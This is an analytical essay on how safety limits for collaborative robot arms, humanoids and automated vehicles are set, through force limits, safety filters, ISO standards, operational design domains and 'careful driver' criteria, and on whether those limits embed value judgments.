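# Physical safety limits in robots and automated vehicles, and the value judgments built into them

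## What a safety envelope is and why its values are disputed

A safety envelope is the set of states and actions within which a machine may operate, including how close it may come to a person. Industrial robots have limits on speed, force and reach, while automated vehicles have limits on speed, following distance and the roads they may use. Engineers write the envelope as numbers and boundaries, and a mechanism separate from the machine's task software enforces it. Most of these machines contain no representation of what the people around them want. This may be evidence that engineers can specify safe behavior without reference to human values, or people may have made the value judgments beforehand and stored them as numbers. Value judgments here are choices about what matters, to whom and how much, that measurement alone does not settle.

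The UR7e, a robot arm with a reach of 850 millimeters, is a simple case. It is a collaborative robot, meaning it can share a workspace with people. Universal Robots' *UR7e User Manual* (2026) lists ten kinds of limit that an installer can set, including limits on speed, momentum and force. According to the company's help page on *Force Limits*, the safety system continuously calculates how much torque each joint may apply, so that the push at the tool and at the elbow stays under the force limit. If the arm exceeds the limit anyway, the system cuts power to the motors. Engineers call this power and force limiting, because the robot may touch a person but only up to a fixed force and pressure. The same force triggers the same stop whether the elbow is pressing on a forearm or a crate, because the limit does not distinguish people from objects or account for what a person wants.

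### How the envelope stays apart from the task

On an arm like this, sensors report position, speed and load, and the safety system compares the readings with stored limits. When a reading passes a limit, the system trips, meaning that it overrides the robot's program and puts the arm into its safe state, the condition its designers chose for it to fall back to. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* defines the safe state as a stop with drive power removed. After a force stop, the ordinary task controller moves the arm back to its earlier position, but Universal Robots notes that the safety function covers only the stop, not this retreat.

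Even the safe state can cause harm. A gripper that loses power may drop what it holds, and the manual tells installers to connect tools so that a power cut creates no hazard.

Control engineers have a general form for this arrangement, the safety filter. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) builds it from a monitor, which judges whether a proposed command would preserve safety, a fallback policy, which can keep the machine safe on its own, and an intervention scheme, which decides which command reaches the motors. Write x for the current state, u for the command that the task software proposes, π(x) for the fallback command, and Δ(x, u) for the monitor's score, positive when the command is safe. The plainest intervention scheme, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) also uses, is a switch:

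φ(x, u) = u if Δ(x, u) > 0, and φ(x, u) = π(x) if Δ(x, u) ≤ 0.

The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the machine starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe indefinitely. The monitor passes only commands that lead to another such state. If it rejects a command, the fallback takes over and, by assumption, also leads to such a state. The machine is therefore safe after one step, and the same reasoning applies to each later step. The argument does not depend on where u came from, so *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) states the result as safety at all times for every task policy, given a certified start. In a real machine, the result also requires a monitor that meets its deadlines, fresh estimates of the state and a feasible alternative to the rejected command, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the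 physical world.

Researchers separated safety from the task partly because most earlier methods for keeping learning controllers safe certified one particular policy, so a new task could require a new certificate. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) traces the alternative to Gillula and Tomlin, who in 2011 proposed computing a safe set of states and a control policy that could override the learner. Methods for verifying controllers also lag years to decades behind the controllers themselves, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), and a guard that engineers can verify lets them use an unverified controller sooner.

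People choose the limits at design time, and the machine operates under them at runtime. This division is clear on the UR7e. The integrator, the firm or person who builds the arm into a workplace, must carry out a risk assessment and set the limits before anyone powers the arm on for the first time. A password protects the settings, the arm has no power while someone changes them, and a checksum on the screen changes with them so that a worker can notice. The division is slightly less clear in other systems. *Run Time Assurance* distinguishes explicit monitors, whose designers compute the safe set offline, from implicit ones, which simulate the backup controller's path while the machine is running. But an implicit monitor only computes whether the machine can stay within constraints that people wrote.

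The induction also does not determine what counts as unsafe, since it is equally valid for a force limit of 1,000 newtons or 50.

### Bodies, behavior and preferences

Saying that a machine "models humans" can mean that it holds facts about their bodies, assumptions about their behavior, or a representation of their preferences. People often switch between these meanings when they argue about robots.

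A model of the human body can be just a table. ISO/TS 15066, the specification for collaborative robots that the International Organization for Standardization issued in 2016, gives a maximum force and pressure for each part of the body. Robotiq's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* (2016) traces these values to pain tests on volunteers. An integrator who uses the table to set a robot arm's force limit builds in a fact about skin and muscle as a single number, without predicting what a person will do next.

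Speed and separation monitoring, in which a robot slows or stops so that it is at rest before a person can reach it, introduces assumptions about behavior, because someone has to assume how fast people approach to calculate the necessary distance. *Human-AI Safety* proposes a more elaborate predictive model of the human, in which a virtual adversary generates pessimistic predictions by choosing actions that are bad for safety. The adversary represents what people might do, whatever they want, so the model works even though hardly anyone wants an accident.

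A safety filter can work without a model of intentions even when a human is at the controls. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a filter for AI-assisted motor racing that monitors the driver's commands and changes them as little as safety allows. By design, it has no explicit representation of what the driver intends.

Neither the force limit nor the protective distance contains a model of human preferences. *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar and Garrabrant, AI safety researchers then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example of such a model: a machine-learning model that accurately predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. Their term "human models" also covers attempts to model or imitate human thinking and behavior, so it probably includes the virtual adversary. The claim that robots stay safe without modeling humans is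 therefore true of many robots if it concerns preferences, doubtful if it concerns behavior, and false of any robot whose force limit comes from a table of pain thresholds.

### Two readings of the same limits

On the value-free reading, these machines show that people can specify safe behavior without reference to human values. The limits are physical quantities, so a technician can check them with a force gauge without relying on anyone's opinion. The same threshold protects workers who want the robot to move faster and workers who want it removed. The filter's guarantee holds for every task policy, whatever its purpose. According to the 2018 paper on predictive safety filters, finding a filter is also generally less complex than finding the best policy for an objective, because the filter only has to keep the system safe, not do the job well. Someone who holds this view can accept that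 a person chose the number, since people also choose a bridge's load limit without building in a theory of what its users want.

The built-in-judgment reading is based on how the limits are chosen. According to Robotiq, a key idea of ISO/TS 15066 is that incidental contact must cause neither pain nor injury. Experiments can find the force at which pain begins, but they cannot establish that pain is the right place to draw the line, when a committee might have drawn it at bruising or at no contact at all. Manufacturers also leave users a good deal of discretion. Hyundai Robotics' *Robot limiting parameters* gives a force limit that the user can set from 50 to 1,000 newtons, with a default of 150. Universal Robots supplies a slider of factory presets from "Most Restricted" to "Least Restricted", and cautions that the presets are only suggestions and do not replace a risk assessment.

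A looser limit increases permissiveness, the amount of useful action that a limit leaves the machine. For instance, a 300-millisecond cap on stopping time also limits speed, because the arm may never move too fast to stop within that time. Another function on the UR7e restricts how hard the wrist can press, so that it does not trap someone between the wrist and the lower arm. It is on by default, but with recent software an integrator can switch it off to get more pushing force, and must then reduce the clamping risk by other means. Universal Robots generally advises installers to use the least restrictive force limits that the risk assessment permits, so that the joints can draw on more torque if they need it. This is sensible engineering advice, and it gives capability priority over further risk reduction once the risk is low enough.

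A risk is "low enough" when it is tolerable, meaning that a society or a standard accepts that level of risk in a given setting. This applies to the safety functions that limit the arm as well as to the arm itself, and people weigh the reliability of those functions against other goods. Universal Robots puts the chance of a dangerous failure in each safety function below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in 5.6 million hours, and says it updated these figures to allow more design flexibility for the sake of its supply chain.

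Both camps could agree on every fact about the UR7e and still disagree about what has to be redone when its job changes. If the specification is free of values, a limit that works in one setting should carry over to another with only new measurements. But if the limit contains a value judgment, someone has to make that judgment again whenever the people, the task or the stakes change.

That difference matters for a proposal in AI safety by Kumar and Garrabrant, who want researchers to put more effort into approaches that work without human models, partly because a system that has learned what people approve of may produce results that merely look good to them. Robots that work beside people without modeling their preferences seem to be a precedent for this. On the value-free reading, the precedent is broad, and designers of more capable systems might hope to extend it. It is narrower on the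 built-in-judgment reading, where a machine can do without a model of preferences as long as people make the value judgments for it and the task doesn't change. Roboticists already face such judgments in practice. A separate enforcement mechanism can hold a general-purpose policy within a narrower scope that engineers have validated, as *Physical AI* notes, but someone has to decide what that scope is.

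### Three questions to put to a limit

Which reading fits a given limit depends on the answers to three questions:

1. What does the machine represent at runtime?
2. Who chose the number or boundary, and what did they trade against what?
3. What happens outside the conditions for which they chose it?

The UR7e's safety system represents very little. It tracks joint angles, speeds and torques, and it compares the positions of a few points with planes that the integrator has defined. These planes restrict only the elbow and the spheres that stand for the tool, and Universal Robots warns that other parts of the arm may cross them.

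Several parties chose the numbers. A committee with members from 24 countries drew up ISO/TS 15066, the manufacturer supplied ranges and presets, and the integrator made the final settings. They mostly traded the chance of hurting someone against the speed and strength available for the work. The worker beside the arm can use a checksum to verify the settings, but the manual assigns the choice to the integrator. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), the text of the specification, describes collaborative operation as a developing field, and the committee expected the force and pressure values to change in later editions.

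The force limit quickly becomes less protective outside the conditions it was set for. Universal Robots says the arm can produce high forces at low speed despite the limit when it is nearly stretched out, or when the tool moves around the base from close by. The safety system does not monitor the gripper. When Roberta Nelson Shea, the company's global technical compliance officer, introduced the specification in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, she asked whether a force-limited robot that handles a knife is an acceptable collaborative application. A force that causes no pain when the robot's rounded elbow pushes against a forearm can cut the skin when applied through a blade, but the force limit is the same in both cases.

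## What robot safety standards fix and what they leave to judgment

The integrator who installs a robot arm and sets its limits works under several layers of standards. ISO 12100 gives a method for assessing the risks of any machine, and ISO 10218 adds requirements for industrial robots. Where the two differ, ISO 10218 takes precedence. The committees that write such standards follow ISO/IEC Guide 51, a joint publication with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that defines terms such as "risk" and "safety". Through these documents, committees have made some decisions for everyone and left others to the integrator.

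### From a hazard to a residual risk

The edition of ISO 12100 in force dates from 2010, and ISO is preparing a replacement. The third draft, BSI's *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026), went out for comment in Britain in July. The second draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), requires designers to take five steps in order:

1. Determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use, any misuse that they can reasonably foresee, and who will be near it.
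2. Identify the hazards and the situations in which people could meet them.
3. Estimate the risk in each situation.
4. Evaluate the risk and decide whether it has to come down.
5. Remove the hazard or reduce the risk, and repeat until the risk is low enough.

Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether people can avoid or limit the harm. ISO does not prescribe a formula for combining these factors, and it accepts that many applications allow only a qualitative estimate.

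An American technical report from 2016 sets out a more specific method. According to Occupational Health & Safety (2018), assessors rate severity from S1 (minor) to S3 (serious), exposure from E0 (prevented) to E2 (high) and avoidance from A1 (likely) to A3 (not possible), and a table assigns a risk level to each combination. Suppose a robot arm could trap a worker's hand against a fixture. If she reaches in every minute, exposure is high, and if the arm moves slowly enough for her to pull back, she can probably avoid the harm. The severity rating depends on which injury the assessor has in mind, and ISO's draft requires assessors to consider the worst one that can realistically occur, even if it is improbable. Accident data can inform each rating, but data alone cannot settle how the table should rank a daily chance of a bruise against a rare chance of an amputation.

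Designers reduce risk in a fixed order. They start with the machine itself, such as by widening a gap so that a hand fits through safely, or by limiting force, mass or speed. If that is not enough, they add guards and protective devices, and finally they warn users about the remaining risk. ISO uses this order because design features tend to keep working, whereas guards can fail, people can bypass them, and users may not follow instructions. ISO counts the remaining, or residual, risk once after the designer's measures and again after the user's.

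The assessment also has to consider what people want. Designers must estimate how tempted users will be to bypass a protective measure, for instance because it slows production or interferes with some other "activity or preference of the user". They must also expect some workers to do a task the easiest way or to feel pressure to keep the machine running. The arm has no model of human preferences, but its designer needs at least a crude one, because a guard doesn't protect workers if they prop it open.

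### Tolerable risk and the values of society

The fourth step needs a threshold, which the standards call tolerable risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the third edition of Guide 51, defines it as the level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", and defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Under these definitions, a machine is safe if its remaining risk is no higher than society's current values allow. The phrase about values goes back at least to the 1999 edition, as quoted in *tolerable risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, Electropedia.

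The committees themselves define safety by reference to values, which is the best evidence in the standards for the view that safety limits contain value judgments. Guide 51 prescribes no survey or public vote to find out what society's values are. It lists those values as one way to determine tolerable risk, alongside the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and factors such as cost-effectiveness. It also directs committees to review the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes further improvements economically feasible.

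The draft of ISO 12100 goes further in this direction. It keeps the phrase about society's values, adds legal requirements as a minimum, and explains in a note that tolerable risk usually means the level at which further feasible measures, or further spending, would no longer reduce the risk significantly. I think this definition still depends on values, because "financially feasible" and "significant" both require a view of how much an avoided injury is worth. So I don't think the note supports the value-free reading, in which designers only have to stop when nothing more is feasible.

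ISO presumes that a design has tolerable risk if it results from the full process, so in practice a designer shows respect for society's values by following that process.

Some choices in these documents are plainly value judgments. Guide 51 counts damage to property and the environment as harm. ISO 12100 covers only harm to people, and its draft explicitly leaves out domestic animals, property and the environment. The draft also ranks four things designers must consider: safety first, then the machine's ability to do its job, then ease of use, then cost.

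Guide 51 advises committees to turn such choices into numbers. It recommends verifiable requirements, such as a stopping distance for a vehicle traveling at 20 kilometers per hour, and discourages subjective terms. It says committees "should consider" writing a brief rationale for their decisions but does not require one, so an integrator may receive a limit without any explanation of the trade-offs behind it.

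### What ISO 10218 settles

ISO published the current edition of its industrial robot standard in February 2025. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it, which ISO regards as partly completed machinery. Part 2 covers the application, in which an integrator has combined the robot with tools and other equipment for a particular job.

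The new edition spells out safety functions that the 2011 edition often only implied. Part 1 has separate requirements for emergency, protective and normal stops, for monitoring speed and standstill, and for limiting stopping time and distance, among others. Part 2 gives each function a default performance level (PL), on a scale from a to e, where a later letter means a more reliable function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by the committee member Matthias Umbreit, gives four examples:

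| Safety function | Status | What it must do | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Mandatory | End all hazardous machine functions | PL c |
| Protective stop | Mandatory | End the hazardous functions that the protective devices control | PL d |
| Enabling function | Required under certain conditions | Trigger a protective stop | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Mandatory | Keep speed at or below 250 millimeters per second | PL d |

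The earlier edition required performance level d (PL d) for safety-related control functions in general. The committee has since lowered the default for the emergency stop, probably because an emergency stop backs up other measures and works only if someone presses it. Designers can also depart from a default, but they must justify doing so with a more comprehensive risk assessment, which takes more work and documentation than accepting the default.

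ISO now also divides robots into two classes. Class I is for very weak robots that can reasonably be judged to pose no significant hazard. Their control functions usually need only PL b, and part 1 includes a test of the maximum force they can exert. All other industrial robots are Class II and must meet the higher requirements. The previous edition set the same requirements for a small, light arm as for a large one, so the classes match the safeguards more closely to the danger, but the committee had to decide how much force counts as insignificant.

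Part 2 now contains most of the material on collaborative robots from the 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066. It lists three kinds of collaboration, which are hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. For power and force limiting, part 2 distinguishes between a body part that the robot clamps and one that it knocks aside. Like the specification, it limits both force and pressure. According to Umbreit, the pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, and the force limits for broad contact with the arm.

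### Why a gentle robot with a knife needs a guard

Control Design reported that Roberta Nelson Shea said even a weak or force-limited robot needs proper guarding if it handles a knife. This is because pressure equals force divided by area. A push of 150 newtons, the default force limit on the Hyundai arm, produces 15 newtons per square centimeter when spread over 10 square centimeters of rounded casing. The same push through 2 centimeters of a blade's edge that is a tenth of a millimeter thick acts on only 0.02 square centimeters and produces 7,500 newtons per square centimeter, or 500 times as much. These dimensions are illustrative, but no plausible change to them would make the blade harmless.

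Lowering the force limit is a poor solution because a robot that cannot press a blade into skin probably cannot cut much else. A fence keeps people away from the blade without reducing the cutting force, but it takes up space and prevents the close cooperation that may have been the reason for buying the robot. The integrator has to decide what to give up.

ISO's 2025 edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be collaborative, not the robot itself. The draft of ISO 12100 applies the same principle to other machines. A designer may compare a band saw for meat with a band saw for wood, but must still assess the risks that come with each material.

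The knife example supports the view that value judgments are built into safety limits less strongly than it first seems to. The aim of protecting the worker from injury is the same with a knife as with a padded gripper, and only the geometry differs. A defender of the value-free view can fairly say that the integrator only has to measure the hazard again, but measurement does not choose between a fence, a blunter tool and a different process. The example better supports a narrower point, that nobody can assess a robot's safety without knowing in advance how it will be used.

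### Rules for working adults

ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that admit only working adults. Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes medical, military and law enforcement uses, as well as consumer products and service robots. The hazards it leaves out include those that arise "when the public or non-working adults have access".

A 40-year-old visitor has much the same skin and muscle as a 40-year-old machine operator, so bodily differences cannot explain why the standard excludes non-working adults. Guide 51 gives a more practical reason. Employers can often control risks through training, procedures and protective equipment that workers have to use, and nobody can count on that in a home or a public place. A trained operator knows where the arm will move and can step aside, while a toddler may walk towards it. In a risk assessment, the force and exposure might be identical for both,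 but the operator would be likely to avoid harm and the toddler would have almost no chance of doing so.

This difference in probability fits the value-free reading reasonably well, but Guide 51 also tells committees to give special consideration to children and other vulnerable consumers, who often cannot understand the risks. It defines tolerable risk relative to "a given context", so society can accept a risk in a factory and reject the same risk in a nursery. Adapting the factory limits for children would therefore require both new pain measurements and a decision about how much risk is acceptable for people who cannot judge it themselves.

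### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Part 2 of ISO 10218 also excludes mobility hazards when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform, an exclusion that matters most for humanoids. Cutting the power to a fixed arm puts it in a safe state because it stops moving. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so it falls over if the power goes off. In *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, Brandt describes the fall of a robot weighing more than 30 kilograms as a physical hazard and not merely a technical failure. He is chief technology officer at Universal Robots, which sells arms that don't have this problem, but his point follows from the physics.

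A walking robot's risk of falling undermines the guarantee behind safety filters, which assumes the machine has a fallback that can keep it safe from its current state. The fallback might be to crouch, sit down or stand still under power, but each of these needs working motors, sensors and software when something has gone wrong. Engineers also have to choose between hazards, since a robot that keeps its motors on to avoid falling onto one person may be pressing against another.

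ISO is working on a standard for humanoid and similar robots, ISO 25785-1. Carole Franklin, director of standards at the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, told ZDNet Korea that the working group could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, because designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels. The group settled on a category that includes two-legged, four-legged and balancing robots that may fall when they lose power. ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard in about May 2028, which Franklin called fast. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

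China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on April 1, 2027, and recommend a maximum speed of 0.5 meters per second near people. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview in Beijing Daily (北京日报), describes this as about half an adult's strolling pace and calls it a red line, although the standards only recommend it.

A speed limit does little to limit the harm from a fall. At 0.5 meters per second, a 30-kilogram robot has a kinetic energy of ½mv², or about 4 joules. If it topples and its center of mass drops by 0.7 meters, it releases mgh, or about 206 joules, roughly 55 times as much. A lighter robot does less damage either way, but the ratio stays the same because both energies are proportional to mass.

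Most of the other Chinese figures in the interview concern ability. Robots must be able to walk stably at 1 meter per second or more on flat ground, twice the recommended speed near people, and to grasp rigid objects with one arm at least 90 percent of the time. E Lei, who heads standards work at the Beijing center that led the drafting of the section on motion control, said robots must update their body state 200 times per second because they can hardly move properly below that rate. He said the figures in general came from repeated discussions with leading firms, start-ups and users. Such discussions are a sensible way to find out what robots can do, but he did not list the people a robot might walk into among those consulted.

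### Who writes the numbers and what the law makes of them

The committees that write the international standards have a similar composition. ISO names robot manufacturers, integrators, and health and safety bodies as the main stakeholders in ISO 10218. It lists employers, employees and trade unions among the other groups that the level of safety can affect, and says that the stakeholder groups had the chance to take part in drafting. Nelson Shea of Universal Robots leads the working group on industrial robots. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on ISO 25785-1. They have met in Boston, Barcelona and Seoul, and travelling to these meetings is probably easier for a manufacturer than for a local union.

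Industry's large role is justified because the people who build robots know best how they fail. Regulators and accident prevention bodies also take part, and Guide 51 came from a joint group that included ISO's consumer policy committee. Still, "the current values of society" enter a robot standard mainly through agreement among the experts who write it, who do not represent society the way a legislature does.

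A standards committee's decisions can acquire legal force. On September 7, 2026, the European Commission listed both parts of ISO 10218 as harmonized standards under the EU's Machinery Directive. A robot whose manufacturer follows them is now presumed to meet the legal safety requirements they cover. The legislature sets the general requirements, and using the committee's numbers becomes the most convenient way to meet them.

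The EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027, but not all the supporting standards are ready. In January 2025, the Commission asked European standards bodies to prepare them within a year. IBF Solutions took that request to include ISO 12100, whose revision was still a draft in July 2026. Standards for humanoids are further behind. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarizes a guide for Robot Magazine that examined five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots and found that none had yet been published.

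According to the same summary, conformity depends on what a robot does, not on its appearance or technology, so one humanoid may fall under different standards on a production line and in a service role. Buyers therefore have to establish where the robot will work, what it will do and which people will be around it before they can choose the standards.

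## Where automated vehicles may drive and how safe they must be

The manufacturer of an automated vehicle specifies in advance the roads, speeds, weather and hours that the vehicle can handle. These conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD), and the manufacturer claims that the vehicle is safe only within them. Regulators then decide whether the vehicle is safe enough under those conditions, usually by comparing it with a human driver.

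### Writing the domain

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard by the engineering association SAE International. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, gives it as the set of operating conditions for which engineers designed the driving system. These include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and road features that must be present or absent. ISO 34503, from 2023, adds a common vocabulary in three groups: scenery such as roads and junctions, environmental conditions such as rain and light, and dynamic elements such as other traffic.

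An invented ODD for a small robotaxi service might look like this:

| Condition | Limit | How the vehicle checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | One mapped district of 60 square kilometers | Compares its estimated position with the boundary |
| Road | Speed limits up to 70 kilometers per hour | Reads its map and the road signs |
| Weather | Moderate rain at most, no snow | Uses a rain sensor, a weather service and the range its sensors achieve |
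| Traffic | No closed roads or emergency scenes | Uses cameras, microphones and messages from the operator |

The conditions in the first two rows are easy to check because they change slowly and can be stored in a map. Rain is harder because the vehicle cannot directly measure whether it can still detect a pedestrian in dark clothes in time. Engineers instead choose something it can measure and set a threshold. A low threshold strands passengers in a drizzle, but raising it lets the vehicle drive in rain that makes it detect people late.

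The last row is the hardest, because a vehicle that fails to recognize a closed road also fails to recognize that it has left its domain. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes robotaxis that dragged downed power lines and emergency tape along a street, and one that drove through a construction zone into wet concrete. Koopman is a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen is a law professor at the University of Miami.

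### What happens at the edge

People kept older machines within their operational design domain (ODD), the conditions they were designed for. A pilot, for instance, was supposed to avoid flying in extreme weather. A driverless vehicle has nobody to do this, so Koopman and Widen want the definition of safety to include enforcing the ODD. The vehicle should refuse a trip that would take it outside its ODD, and it should respond acceptably when conditions change suddenly, as when fog comes down.

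The response depends on the level of automation. At SAE's level 3, the system asks the person in the driver's seat to take over. At level 4, the system must itself bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip should not continue. This is the counterpart to a robot arm's safe state. The drafters of new UN rules have since chosen a more modest term. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, an entry on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, records a proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in part of the text.

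Stopping an automated vehicle can create risks. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department's count later rose to 74. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents injured a person, but blocking a fire engine delays its response. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives another example, based on a real crash. A robotaxi turned left across traffic at night because it expected an oncoming car to slow down and turn. When the car kept coming, the robotaxi made an emergency stop in that car's lane, and they collided.

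Someone also has to decide whether stopping in an unsafe place counts as a failure. SAE's *ADS* (April 2026) pointed out that the draft UN rules required no report when a vehicle reached its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place. The draft also didn't define an unsafe place.

### Boundaries on a map

The geographic part of an operational design domain (ODD) is a geofence, a map boundary that limits where a vehicle or drone may go. Software can store it as a polygon, a list of corner coordinates. To test whether the machine is inside, the software draws an imaginary line outward from its position and counts how many times the line crosses the boundary. The machine is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. A robotaxi rarely comes near the edge because its route planner uses only roads within the polygon. A person steers a drone, so its software has to prevent takeoff or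 stop the drone at the boundary. The calculation is the same whether the polygon surrounds a runway or a politician's house, and it doesn't take the pilot's intentions into account.

For over a decade, the Chinese drone maker DJI enforced no-fly zones around places such as airports, although the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not require it to. In January 2025 the company announced that it would replace these zones in the United States with "Enhanced Warning Zones" based on FAA data. A pilot who enters one gets an alert but can dismiss it and keep flying. DJI justified the change by saying that the operator bears final responsibility for a flight. The drones could still determine their position, and unauthorized flights in that airspace were still illegal, so the only change was in who DJI thought should prevent them.

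Blocking a drone from a restricted zone and only warning its pilot are both defensible policies. An enforced zone stops a careless pilot, but it also stops a rescue team that has permission to fly and is waiting for DJI to unlock its drone. A warning lets both fly. A defender of the value-free reading can correctly reply that a drone near an aircraft engine is dangerous under either policy, and that danger explains why the zone exists. But it doesn't settle whether the drone should block the flight or leave the decision to the pilot.

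The boundary of a robotaxi's driving area also determines who is exposed to it. Of the San Francisco fire department's 74 incidents, 11 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small district with many disadvantaged residents. The district is also one of the busiest areas for emergency calls, which may explain much of the cluster, but Koopman and Widen find it concerning that robotaxi companies kept testing there. A company could have excluded the district with a small change to the boundary on its map.

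### Comparing a vehicle with a human driver

Within its domain, the vehicle must still be safe enough. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Like the committees that define tolerable risk for robots, its drafters leave it to society to decide which risks are acceptable. The German, British and UN criteria are more specific about what the vehicle's safety should be compared with.

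An ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published its rules in 2017. Under rule 2, licensing automated systems is unjustifiable unless they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission calls this a "positive balance of risks", and engineers now usually call it "positive risk balance". Under rule 3, risks that technology cannot avoid may be acceptable if the balance is positive. The wording does not specify which human drivers to compare with, how to add up different harms, or how large the improvement has to be.

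Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a stricter comparison. It requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles, framed so that authorized vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and so that road safety in Great Britain will be better with them than without them. Older British law similarly defines careless driving as driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. If all human drivers together injured 10 people per 100 million miles, and careful and competent ones injured 6, an automated vehicle that injured 8 would satisfy the German rule but not the British one. The Act does not specify a careful driver's safety record but leaves that to the principles, on which the government began asking for evidence in June 2025.

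Under the UN criterion, an automated driving system must be free of unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved the rules on June 24, 2026. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, identical rules went to separate votes under two treaties. Parties to the 1958 agreement, including European countries and Japan, recognize one another's approvals, so a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others. The United States, China and Canada voted under the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

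The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in late 2026. On July 30, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object by the end of January 2027. Under the 1998 agreement, each country decides what to adopt into its own law. The law firm Sidley Austin says the United States will almost certainly not copy the text.

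Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also reports that the draft sets no quantitative performance thresholds. It says the draft requires, for example, that the vehicle's driving "shall not cause a collision". The manufacturer submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The manufacturer must also describe the ODD, have its safety management audited, and monitor and report on its vehicles after they go on sale.

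This leaves much of the interpretation of "competent and careful" to manufacturers. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they apply the concept, and no single approach is presumed better. The UK's proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) mentions approaches based on a reference driver or on behavior. With a reference driver, a company might imagine someone with a fixed reaction time and check that its vehicle avoids every crash that person would avoid. At 50 kilometers per hour, a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds travels about 10 meters before braking, and one who reacts in 1.5 seconds travels about 21. The company has to decide which reaction time a competent and careful driver should have, since measuring how fast people react doesn't settle it.

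The definition of a road user raised a question of values. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an expert from the organization Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition. The draft already described animal behavior that a vehicle may have to deal with, in as much detail as the behavior of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the matter.

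### Why a lower total of harm may not be enough

Koopman and Widen argue that a positive risk balance, meaning less overall harm than human drivers cause, is necessary but not sufficient. In their deliberately extreme example, automated vehicles halve road deaths, but every person they still kill is a child getting on or off a school bus. The example has become slightly more plausible since US regulators began investigating Waymo vehicles that passed stopped school buses.

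Automated vehicles can reduce total harm while exposing one group to more of it, a problem called risk transfer. Goodall, a researcher, imagines a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. A 2020 expert report for the European Commission states that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if the total falls. Britain's Law Commission also recommended in 2022 that automated vehicles should not shift risk onto vulnerable groups.

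A strict ban on risk transfer would keep Goodall's vehicle off the road, and 900 more people would die, so the ban needs a strong justification. One is that the occupants benefit from the ride, while pedestrians only face the danger. Koopman and Widen rely more on a prediction that the public will not accept such a vehicle. They may well be right, but public rejection alone doesn't show that a policy that would save lives is wrong. A company could often repair the fault that harms pedestrians and keep most of the benefit, so the choice is less stark than in Goodall's example.

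Koopman and Widen argue that the law should hold a computer driver to the same standard of negligence as a human driver and make the manufacturer responsible. In one of their examples, a vehicle runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a crosswalk while its occupant sleeps in a seat that reclines for naps. A human driver who did this would probably be negligent, however good their record, because courts judge the particular act. US regulators already act on specific faults in this way, as in a recall of Tesla vehicles whose software let them roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

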